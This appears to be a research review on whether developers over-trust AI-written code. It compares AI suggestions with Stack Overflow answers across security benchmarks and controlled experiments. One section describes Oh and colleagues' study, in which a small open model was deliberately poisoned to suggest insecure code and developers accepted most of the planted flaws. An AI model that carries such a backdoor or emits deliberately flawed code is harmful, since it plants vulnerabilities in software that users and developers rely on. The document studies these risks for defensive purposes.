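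*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), another password study, reports similar evidence. In it, 38% of developers hashed the passwords and 14% salted them, although developers thought they were storing them correctly. Of the 30 freelancers who said they store passwords securely without being asked, 14 had first delivered insecure code. One freelancer who used a fast hash without a salt called it "almost impossible to compromise", while another who was unsure which method to use scored 6 out of 7.

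None of these results shows whether developers feel surer of pasted code than of code they write themselves. The copying studies can therefore support predictions about reliance, but they provide little evidence about trust and overconfidence. To find out whether AI assistants make developers overconfident, researchers need to include a group without an assistant in the same experiment, because the 10 points from 40 students at one German university are too rough a baseline.

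### How an AI suggestion differs from an answer page

| | Answer page | AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A public score | None |
| Date | On every post | None, and the model may have learned from old code |
| Comments | Any reader can add a warning for later readers | Usually nobody else sees the suggestion |
| Author | A user with a reputation score | No visible author, only a product |
| Fit | Answers somebody else's question | Uses the developer's own names and files |
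| Questions | The reader can post a comment and wait | The developer can ask and get a reply at once |

Some of these differences remove clues that were weak anyway, but a missing date is a loss, since a careful reader might have wondered about a tutorial from 2013. The closer fit can help, because an assistant can write the salt that the student left out. It can also hurt, because a developer who has nothing to adapt has less reason to read the code.

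Being able to ask questions can also either help or harm security. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password task with 21 students, some of whom had to use an AI assistant. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one of them, with a secure example. The student could not load the necessary library, told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible, and asked for another way to hash a password. The new answer used a fast hash with no salt, and the finished solution scored 2 out of 7. The advice on a web page would not have changed in response to the student's request, but a student who got stuck there could have gone to a worse page.

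### Prediction 1: developers accept code that works, whether or not it is secure

The Android experiment is the best evidence for this. The Stack Overflow and free-choice groups opened 20 relevant threads with usable code, of which 10 had only insecure code, 7 had only secure code and 3 had both. Someone who pasted working code from a random thread would get insecure code between 50% and 65% of the time. In the Stack Overflow group, 49% of working solutions were insecure. The comparison is rough, because some threads were visited more than others and not every solution came from a thread, but there is little sign that people sorted secure code from insecure code.

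The prediction applies to developers who aren't thinking about security. In the password-storage task of the same experiment, the 16 people who mentioned security aloud produced seven working solutions, all of them secure.

Researchers could test this with AI assistants by showing developers working suggestions, some secure and some not, without mentioning security. If developers accept the secure ones much more often, so that discrimination is well above zero, the prediction is wrong. An experiment that tells participants to look for vulnerabilities does not test this prediction.

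### Prediction 2: popularity and authority move developers more than warnings do

This prediction has the weakest support of the four. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with warnings beneath them appeared in more apps than those without, but popular posts attract both readers and warnings. In the 2018 password study, one student called a solution optimal because it used the bcrypt code with the "highest vote" on Stack Overflow. Nine freelancers said they trusted standards or well-known code to be secure. Four of them used bcrypt or PBKDF2, and the other five used weaker methods.

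However, only eight of Bai and colleagues' 104 respondents mentioned upvotes when they explained how they judge code, and three mentioned comments. People may not notice what sways them. Following upvotes doesn't necessarily lead to bad code. Among the threads that Acar and colleagues' participants opened, the median was 145 upvotes for those with secure code and 14 for those with insecure code, though with so few threads this could be chance.

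An AI suggestion has no votes, so a well-known product name or an explanation that calls the code standard practice would have to take their place. The prediction fails if a specific warning beside a flawed suggestion deters more developers than those signs attract.

### Prediction 3: developers rarely revisit the code they adopt

Experiments end when the task does, so the evidence for this prediction comes from code that developers had already published. Jallow and colleagues found 43 projects that had missed a security fix to a Stack Overflow snippet. None of Bai and colleagues' 15 interviewees had heard of the flaw before the interview. Afterwards, two fixed it, one deleted the project, one closed his GitHub account and 11 changed nothing.

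Difficulty does not seem to be the main obstacle. When freelancers handed in code that left passwords unprotected, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Half of the 18 freelancers they asked sent new code within about three hours, and 12 of the 18 switched to hashing. They had to be asked, though, and clients seldom check pasted code.

A low rate of changes to AI-written code would not by itself confirm the prediction, because developers also leave their own working code alone. Researchers would have to compare AI-written and hand-written code of the same age in the same projects. The prediction fails if developers fix vulnerabilities in AI-written code at least as often as in hand-written code, which could happen if an assistant makes old code easy to review.

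### Prediction 4: code is about as secure as its source

This follows almost directly from the first prediction. Suppose a fraction *f* of the suggestions is flawed, and developers accept flawed and sound suggestions at the same rate *a*. Then:

$$\text{Flawed share of accepted code} = \frac{af}{af + a(1-f)} = f$$

A developer who can't tell good suggestions from bad ends up with the same mix that the source offers, however many they accept. That would explain why copying was associated with insecure code in the Android experiment and with secure code in the password study. The freelancers' copied code was as mixed as the web pages it came from.

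For AI assistants, this means a model that writes more secure code should lead to more secure programs, even if developers judge suggestions no better than before. The prediction fails if developers with a safer assistant produce programs that are no safer. This could happen if they edit out the protection or ask for something simpler, as the student who could not load bcrypt did. It could also happen if they stop checking, which would let the remaining flaws through more often.

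## How secure AI-written code is compared with the answers it replaces

If prediction 4 is right, the security of what developers ship depends mainly on how good the assistant's suggestions are. Judging whether developers trust the assistant too much or too little also requires knowing how good those suggestions are.

Estimates of the share of AI-written code with security flaws range from 12% to 97%. The studies tested different models and counted different things, from scanning-tool warnings to attacks that worked against a running program.

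### The same questions, put to ChatGPT

*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared Java code from ChatGPT with code from Stack Overflow security answers that Chen and colleagues had labelled by hand. The researchers checked the code with CodeQL, a GitHub scanner that looks for known patterns of flaws. CodeQL needs Java code that compiles, and only 216 of the 3,739 snippets in those answers did. The researchers sent the matching questions to gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a 2023 ChatGPT model, and asked for compilable Java. Dropping the replies that failed to compile left 108 pairs of snippets.

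| What CodeQL reported | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one warning (of 108) | 87 | 83 |
| Warnings in total | 248 | 302 |
| Weak encryption or hashing | 95 | 122 |
| Password or key written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Badly seeded random numbers | 0 | 16 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 13 | 12 |

The abstract reports 20% fewer vulnerabilities for ChatGPT, though 18% is closer. The difference in totals is statistically significant, but the test treats every warning as independent, even though a single Stack Overflow snippet had 24 of them. Developers paste one snippet at a time, and about four in five snippets from either source had at least one warning. Neither that share (p = 0.76) nor the number of warnings per snippet (p = 0.25) differed significantly between the two sources.

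ChatGPT used weak encryption less often than the answers it replaces, but it wrote passwords into the code more often, perhaps because the prompt required a complete program, which needed some value for the password. Faulty certificate checks, which include the empty TrustManager, were about equally common in both.

The real rate of vulnerabilities is probably lower than four in five, because the CodeQL rules that Hamer and colleagues used also flag code-quality problems, such as files left open and comparisons that are always true. Chen and colleagues had read the full set of answers and judged 45% of them insecure. The comparison between AI-written code and the answers is still fair, since Hamer and colleagues applied the same rules to both.

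In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) took 100 Stack Overflow questions about encryption in Java, all from posts that contained at least one security mistake, and gave them to GPT-3.5. Two human reviewers checked the replies against 13 rules, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 100 replies, 67 were about as helpful as the answer the questioner had accepted, but only 3 broke none of the rules.

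Most of the mistakes came from the questions. When someone posted code with a weak cipher and asked about an error message, ChatGPT would address the error and keep the cipher. People on Stack Overflow had done much the same. Of 209 posts with an accepted answer and at least one mistake, only 17 (8%) had an accepted answer that fixed the problem or warned about it. The samples are small, so I would not read much into the gap between 3% and 8%.

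When Firouzi and Ghafari asked for a "secure" solution, 42 replies passed. Another 26 passed when they also asked about each remaining insecure line. The rules were strict, since nearly all of the last 32 failures involved CBC, an encryption mode that Firouzi and Ghafari themselves consider safe in some settings.

In one exchange, the prompt asked ChatGPT for a secure algorithm, no hard-coded secrets and a check of every line. The reply still contained a hard-coded password and a fixed salt, the text "deliciously salty". When asked about the salt line alone, ChatGPT correctly explained what was wrong with it.

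### Early completions and short tasks

Both of those studies tested 2023-era models. The best-known older figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early completion tool. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where a well-known flaw could easily occur, and had Copilot continue them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. This rate applies to situations chosen to invite mistakes, which are less common in everyday code. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated the Python part with a newer Copilot, and the vulnerable share fell from 36.5% to 27.3%.

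Few of these studies report how often people would have made the same mistake. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) tested this by giving Copilot the code that preceded vulnerabilities that human programmers had introduced and later fixed. Copilot recreated the vulnerable version about 33% of the time and the fixed version about 25%. Copilot did better than the original programmers, but the sample included only cases where they had introduced a vulnerability.

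The press now most often quotes figures from Veracode, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the result. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time.

The test consists of 80 short coding tasks, each of which can be completed in a secure or an insecure way, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The prompts don't mention security, and Veracode checks which version the model wrote. The 56% figure is therefore how often models write the secure version without being asked to, on tasks where an insecure version is also possible. It isn't the share of all AI-written code that is secure, and it doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the flaws in a finished program.

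Pass rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of flaw. Models passed 87% of the time on encryption and 83% on SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. They passed only 15% of the time on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's records. A safe standard call is usually enough for the first two, but for the others the model has to work out which data came from outside.

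By October the average had risen to 62%, according to Veracode (2026), with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. In the blog post *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) broke the gain down by vulnerability type. Scores for encryption and SQL injection hardly changed, and the score for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%, so log injection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Veracode presents 73% as a jump from a previous record of 68%, but Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini eleven months earlier, so the best score has barely changed.

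### Attacking the finished program

Scanners look for suspicious patterns, so they can flag harmless code and miss real vulnerabilities. Some academic benchmarks attack the running program instead. One of them, BaxBench, has 392 web back-end tasks in six programming languages, according to *MACGen* (2026). The broadest recent test of this kind is in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which Wu, Ge and colleagues published in October 2026.

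The researchers built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities by removing the code around each one, sometimes a single function, sometimes whole files or thousands of lines of the project. An agent then had to write the missing code from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked, then replayed an attack against it.

Six agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack for 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks, but that code was also secure for only 24.7%, so 72% of its working programs were still vulnerable.

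In one task, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports files from an uploaded archive. The description said to parse each file as YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi-K3 read eleven other files for context, wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, tested its work and fixed a bug with damaged archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the library's default YAML loader, which lets an attacker choose what kind of object the program creates by naming it in the uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader. A developer who tried both loaders with ordinary files would have seen no difference, much as with the TrustManager.

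The agents did best on memory safety, where the defence is a local check that careful programmers write anyway. Across all six agents, 34% of those attempts were both working and secure, compared with 0.7% for flaws that let a server reveal data it should withhold. The agents were not told which data was private and seldom worked it out. When Wu and colleagues retested four models with a reminder to write secure code, the working-and-secure share rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of them and by 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the models still failed most of the tasks.

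The benchmark has no human comparison group, so it can't show that agents write worse code than people. Human developers had left a vulnerability at every site it uses, and the researchers favoured the more difficult cases. The 25% figure is also not an estimate for ordinary work, where many tasks offer no opportunity for a serious flaw. The result does show that whether a program works is weak evidence of whether it is secure, even with strong 2026 models.

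Wu and colleagues also had security experts examine 20 failed attempts per model. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 did so even more literally. Developers did something similar when they copied code from Stack Overflow.

### Agents copy from the code around them

Prediction 4 is that code is about as secure as its source. The source of an AI suggestion is partly the model and partly the model's context. In the encryption study, for example, flaws in the questions reappeared in the answers. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this directly in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026).

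Researchers chose 20 places in five C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed and the project had similar code elsewhere. They blanked out the code at each place and asked an agent to write it again. The agent did the same task in two copies of the project, which differed only in whether the similar code included the proper check. They then ran the program on an input known to crash the flawed version.

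All five agents produced secure solutions less often when the nearby code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The group also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were newer than anything Wu and colleagues tested. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote web applications in a folder beside unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of programs that were both working and secure by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

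The 35-point figure applies to cases where a close template exists. About half of the vulnerabilities in the researchers' starting collection could be isolated in a single function, and fewer than a third of those had similar code elsewhere. The result is still strong evidence that the neighbouring code caused the difference, because nothing else varied.

The agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time when asked to review their own flawed code. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. The second number is weaker evidence because a model's account of its reasons may be wrong, but it fits the experiment's results.

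Telling the agents to be careful with existing code helped some of them, but in the web tasks it also reduced the benefit of having secure code nearby. The agents seem to have copied less of everything, like a developer after a general warning, instead of separating sound patterns from flawed ones.

This fits prediction 4, with the agent doing the copying. It also means that the same assistant can be a good source in one project and a bad one in another, so a developer who has used it in a clean codebase may trust it too much in a neglected one. The full prediction is about the programs people end up with, so testing it requires studying people as well as agents.

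### AI-written code in public projects

Searches of public projects measure the AI-written code that developers kept, whereas benchmarks measure what models write on request. For *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 733 snippets that developers had identified as written by Copilot or one of two similar tools. Scanners found 43 types of security weakness, affecting 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones.

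A later and larger search found a lower rate. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files attributed to AI and found at least one flaw in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. The lower rate doesn't show that AI code improved, because the two searches used different scanners and samples. Scanners also find only what their rules cover, and the flaws that agents most often leave, such as revealing private data, tend to have no fixed pattern for a rule to match.

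*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject, instead of finished files. Of the pull requests it studied, all opened by AI agents and discussed by nobody, 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is only partly reassuring, because a small edit to a mature project often has no opportunity to add a flaw, and an unchanged count can also mean that a request removed one flaw and added another.

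The same study found that a request's effect on security made no difference to whether maintainers accepted it. Prediction 1 would lead us to expect this, but so few requests affected security that maintainers had little to react to.

### Most AI-written code carries no mark

All of these searches depend on a record that AI was involved. An agent that opens a pull request from its own account is easy to identify, which is why *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) could draw on a collection of more than 33,000 pull requests. Some agents also note their involvement in the description of each change. But code completions leave no such record, and neither does code pasted from a chat window unless the developer mentions it in a comment.

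The labelled code may therefore be unusual. Developers who credit the tool may be more careful than others, or they may be beginners publishing exercises. These two possibilities would bias the result in opposite directions.

Missing labels also spoil the comparison with human code. Suppose a researcher treats all unlabelled code as human, when a share *u* of it is really AI-written. If the labelled code is typical of AI code, then:

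$$\text{Observed gap} = (1-u)\times(\text{AI flaw rate} - \text{human flaw rate})$$

If 12% of AI-written files and 8% of human files are flawed, and half the unlabelled files are AI-written, 10% of the unlabelled files will be flawed. The gap between AI-written and unlabelled files will then be 2 points, although the gap between AI and human files is 4. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of committed code in organisations that have adopted the tools. Sun and colleagues cite a figure of 75% for new code at Google, which would cut the measured gap to 1 point. Studies of recent projects could easily miss a real difference between AI and human code.

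The same problem hinders testing of prediction 3, that developers rarely revisit the code they adopt. To measure how long a flaw lasts, researchers need to know when it was introduced, when it was fixed, and who or what wrote the code. Fu and colleagues scanned code as it stood, which provides neither date and identifies the author only if the code is labelled.

Fixes are easier to date because GitHub's security advisories, which describe known vulnerabilities, often link to the changes that repaired them. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searched those repairs for traces of coding agents, but treats its matches as candidates because a trace doesn't prove that a machine wrote the fix. Tracing the origin of a flaw is even harder, because the line may have come from an unmarked AI completion years earlier, and a person's later edit can hide any evidence of that.

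So the support for prediction 3 still comes mainly from code that people copied from other people. Agents could weaken it if they make old code easy to check and repair. Until someone checks that code, though, an old flaw can do more harm than a forgotten Stack Overflow snippet did, because agents working on the project may use it as a model for new code.

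## Controlled experiments on developers with and without an AI assistant

The most reliable way to learn how an AI assistant changes the code people write is to set developers the same task and give the assistant to only some of them. At least six such experiments, with between 25 and 159 people each, have looked at security, and the two best known led to nearly opposite conclusions.

### An assistant that seemed to do harm

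The main evidence against assistants comes from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023). They gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, up to two hours to complete five short programming tasks. A randomly chosen 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without it. The assistant had its own panel, so people copied code from it into their editor much as they would from a web page. All participants could search the web and knew that the tasks were related to security.

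The shares below count everyone in each group, including people whose programs did not work. The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for security classes, student status and years of programming.

| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without | p-value for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.018 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.166 |
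| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 0.562 |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 0.279 |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 0.254 |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, and the abstract describes the group's code as significantly less secure. The regression gives that claim weaker support. With all five tasks pooled, the odds of a secure solution were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.28 to just above 1, where 1 means no difference. Encryption looks significant on its own, but because they tested five tasks, Perry and colleagues applied a correction that required a p-value below 0.01.

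One of the headline figures is probably wrong as well. Perry and colleagues report in the text that 36% of the assisted group (12 people) and 7% of the control group (one person) wrote database code open to SQL injection (p = 0.041). But their table lists 21% of the control group (three people) as insecure on that task. The table is more likely to be right, because with 7% the control group's results add up to only 85%. With 21%, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

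Even so, the screen recordings make some harm plausible. One person asked for a function that opens a file, then asked the assistant to refuse files outside the folder `/safedir`. It added a check that the path starts with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../private` passes that check but leads outside the folder, because `..` means "go up one level". People who wrote a correct check either knew to resolve the path first or learned it from the web, which Perry and colleagues suspect the assisted group used less. Another person received insecure signing code, added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the code when the tests passed.

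On every task, the assisted group also rated its answers as more secure than the control group rated its own. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

In the assisted group, people who wrote insecure code for the folder task rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, against 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. But only four assisted people solved that task securely, and the same comparison for the signing task (3.53 against 1.0) depends on a single person. People gave these ratings after finishing, so we can't tell whether trust led to insecure code or whether security knowledge led to both less trust and better code. The second explanation has some support, since people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's encryption answers, against 22% for everyone else, and 7% of its database answers,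 against 25%. The assistant's code also needed significant edits in 87% of the secure solutions.

### Little sign of harm in C

In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students had two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half had a completion tool running on a faster but weaker Codex model. Three of the researchers then read all the code together, without knowing which group had written each program.

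The researchers compared the number of severe flaws per line using a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment's side effects are not much worse than the old one's. They wanted to rule out a flaw rate more than 10% higher with the assistant than without it. They could do so for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06), although they describe both results as significant.

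The assisted group wrote longer programs (281 lines on average, against 248), so counting flaws per line favours it. Its code averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function, against 2.09 for the control group. It also produced more functions that compiled, 204 against 139, and those functions contained 451 severe flaws, against 290 in the control group's. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the assistant introduced no new security risks. That is reasonable for a typical function, but a company that shipped everything its developers finished would have shipped more functions and more severe flaws with the assistant.

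The tool logged its suggestions, so the researchers could trace where the flaws in the assisted group's code came from. Students had written 60% of that code themselves, and their parts contained 63% of the flaws. The model's code therefore had flaws at about the same rate as theirs.

The researchers followed one flaw more closely, in which the program may keep using memory after releasing it. It ended up in the code of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion. Once it was in the file, the model often suggested it again. By my count from the paper's table, the tool offered these students the flaw 230 times and they accepted it 53 times. The 177 suggestions they didn't accept are weak evidence that they were watching for the flaw, since the tool can offer much the same code each time a student stops typing. Sandoval and colleagues did not ask the students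 how secure they thought their programs were.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, nearly all students, write two C programs, one to sign in a user and one to process a file of transactions. Each person used GitHub Copilot for one program and not for the other. The researchers told everyone to write secure code, and scored each working solution from 0 (it had every flaw they looked for) to 100 (it had none of them).

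On the sign-in program, the median score was the same with and without Copilot. On the transactions program, which people found harder, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. The abstract presents this as a benefit for harder problems, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who got both programs working, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine without it, though these comparisons partly reflect the difference in difficulty between the programs.

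Participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions, with almost no difference between the easy and the hard program, and edited about a fifth of those they accepted. After 58% of the tasks, they rated the security of their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. On the hard program, people with Copilot were more confident than people without it. They also scored a little higher, so the extra confidence may have had some basis.

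### How developers respond to deliberately bad suggestions

The quality of the assistant varies between experiments, which makes it hard to tell how much checking developers do. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by altering a small open model so that it suggested insecure code. They recruited 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten could describe what they wanted and receive a block of code, ten got completions as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers did not tell participants the purpose of the experiment, though the instructions asked for an application that stored users' social security numbers securely.

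The table shows how many developers in each group of ten wrote each flaw, with the number who took it directly from the tool in brackets.

| Flaw | Code on request | Completions | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 10 (9) | 8 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 (8) | 3 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 (9) | 8 (3) | 9 |
| Letting an attacker run system commands | 7 (7) | 5 (3) | 2 |

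Developers who could request code accepted the planted flaw in 33 of 40 cases. The suggestions on these four points were all meant to be bad, so the experiment can't measure how well developers tell good suggestions from bad ones, even though the 83% acceptance rate resembles an over-reliance rate.

Most of these developers skimmed the code, concentrating on its logic. Four were not confident that they understood it and simply ran it to see if it met the requirements. One developer, who rejected the tool's code on two tasks, was worried about whether it would work. He said he would "be totally okay with using the suggested code" if he knew the tool worked.

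The completion group did better largely because it used the web. Completions offer little help with an empty file, so most of these developers began by searching for an example and then pasted or retyped it. In the group without a tool, four people used the same web page, whose encryption example was secure. Copying from the web helped them write secure code, as it had helped the students who found good pages on password storage. It did not help with SQL injection, where nine of the ten people without a tool wrote vulnerable code. The tenth said he had made his code secure by accident while changing it several times to remove errors.

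Security knowledge made little difference. Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, and of those twelve, none of the eight who had an AI tool used a safe encryption key. Several said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

Oh and colleagues asked developers how well they understood their code, but not how secure they thought it was. On encryption, which was unfamiliar to most of them, both groups with a tool were more confident than the group without one. On the other two tasks, the group without a tool was the most confident. All ten developers who could request code rated the system-command task "very easy", and seven of their solutions were open to attack.

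The researchers also surveyed 238 other people, mostly students. About 51% said they often or always trusted completions, compared with 12% for tools that write code on request. The laboratory results pointed the other way, with developers taking far more flawed code from tools that write code on request than from completions. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people, and most of the surveyed completion users had used IntelliSense, a long-standing editor feature.

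### Newer models and more working code

Jost and colleagues ran the largest of the six experiments, with 159 developers recruited through a freelancing site. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Each developer wrote part of a small Python web application in which people register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each of the 138 working programs one point for each of five types of flaw it avoided.

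The mean scores were 1.81 with no AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. The paid group scored significantly higher than the group with no AI before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.025) but not after it (p = 0.065). A small benefit seems more likely than none, though the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers also excluded 30 people for using the wrong tools or none, 14 of them from the free group, so the groups they compared differed somewhat from the ones they had set up.

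The averages hide large differences between types of flaw.

| Programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Password storage improved most, from 40% insecure without AI to 19% across the two Gemini groups. Jost and colleagues do not report a test for each flaw, but a simple test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.006, which would remain significant after correcting for five flaws. Gemini made no difference to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request, such as one to delete a link. Hashing a password takes one or two library calls, and many developers know they should do it.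 The usual defence against request forgery is a secret token in every form, and only four participants mentioned taking any measures against this attack.

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't replace programming experience, which did improve scores significantly. However, the paper gives two sizes for that effect. One passage reports that an increase of one standard deviation in experience, or about five years, multiplies the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43, but the table and a later sentence give 1.23. The table also gives 1.54 for the paid version of Gemini, which, taken literally, makes it worth about ten years of experience. The estimates are too imprecise for that comparison, but they don't show that experience matters more than the tool.

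Users of the free and paid versions of Gemini trusted it about equally to write secure code, rating it 4.20 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Developers rated the security of their own solutions at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with the free version and 5.48 with the paid one. These ratings rose in the same order as the scores, but all three groups were fairly confident in programs that avoided only about two flaws in five. When they explained their trust, 41 people said that they could check Gemini's suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources, and 17 said that the suggestions mostly worked. Six mentioned that Google had made it, and one user of the paid version reasoned that "it must generate good code, right?"

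In the other recent experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 Java developers, all professionals, did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. The first task was to open a TLS connection to a server. The second was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which gives a program limited access to an account without the password. The researchers told the developers that their code would be judged on both function and security.

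All participants completed the TLS task, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it (p = 0.007). None of the solutions the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

To pass, a TLS solution had to specify a modern protocol version, check the certificate, and check that the certificate's name matched the server. All 44 developers left out the name check and therefore failed, so pass rates can't show whether the assistant helped. Counts of individual flaws are more informative, but they barely differ between the groups. With Copilot, 18 of 22 developers used an old protocol version or did not specify one, compared with 19 of 22 without it.

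Only three of the 44 developers wrote code that accepted every certificate, which is the flaw in the empty TrustManager. One of the three had Copilot. The researchers had installed the server's certificate on each machine in advance, so the standard check succeeded and developers had no error message to get rid of. That probably explains the low number better than anything about the developers or the tool.

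The OAuth result resembles that of the Android experiment, in which the Stack Overflow group got more done and wrote more insecure code. Copilot doubled the number of working programs, but all of them lacked several protections. If a developer would have given up without the assistant, using it produces an insecure program that would not otherwise exist.

Copilot also had no significant effect on how secure developers believed their solutions were. Across both tasks, developers agreed or strongly agreed that they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and 31 of 44 without it. No checked solution was fully secure, so overconfidence was about 70 percentage points in both conditions. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in three cases with Copilot and eight without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

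Only seven developers mentioned security in a prompt to Copilot, and five had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review his OAuth code, received several sensible recommendations and finished without acting on them. The other told Copilot that it was a security expert, and it replied with code that accepted every certificate. When he asked it to check the code again for security, it fixed the problem.

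Mousavi and colleagues then tried the second approach on the 38 chat sessions that were still available, adding one final request to each: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 protocol errors and the one case where the code accepted every certificate. It fixed only 42% of the missing name checks, and mentioned the problem without fixing it in 45% of the remaining cases. For OAuth, it gave advice on storing secrets and access tokens but missed three other types of flaw. No developers took part in this test, so it doesn't show what they would have done with the advice.

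### Why the results disagree

| Study | People | Assistant | Did they know security mattered? | Security with the assistant | Confidence with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex | Yes | Probably worse, except in C | Higher |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Weaker Codex model | Not emphasised | Similar per function | Not measured |
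| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot | Yes | No clear difference | Higher on the harder task |
| Oh and colleagues | 30 professionals | Altered to be insecure | Only in part | Worse | Mixed |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 freelancers | Gemini | Yes | Perhaps slightly better | Slightly higher |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot with GPT-4o | Yes | No clear difference | The same |

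Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute much of the disagreement to inconsistent methods. The choice of model seems to explain some of it too, since the experiments with newer models found less harm. It can't explain all of it, because Perry and colleagues used a stronger Codex model than Sandoval and colleagues did and found more harm.

The choice of task explains more of the difference in results. The three sets of results in C agree fairly well, including those from Perry and colleagues' C task, where the assisted group did no worse. Unaided developers wrote poor C code anyway, with about two severe flaws per function in the shopping-list program. For encryption, people without an assistant often found a secure example on the web, and those who used Codex instead lost that advantage. For passwords, 40% of unaided freelancers made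 a mistake that Gemini often avoided.

These differences fit prediction 4, that code is about as secure as its source, as long as we compare the assistant with the source it replaces. An assistant that writes mediocre code can make code less secure where good examples are easy to find, and more secure where developers would otherwise have done worse. We can't predict which will happen from the flaw rates of models tested alone, because those tests don't measure what developers would have done without the model.

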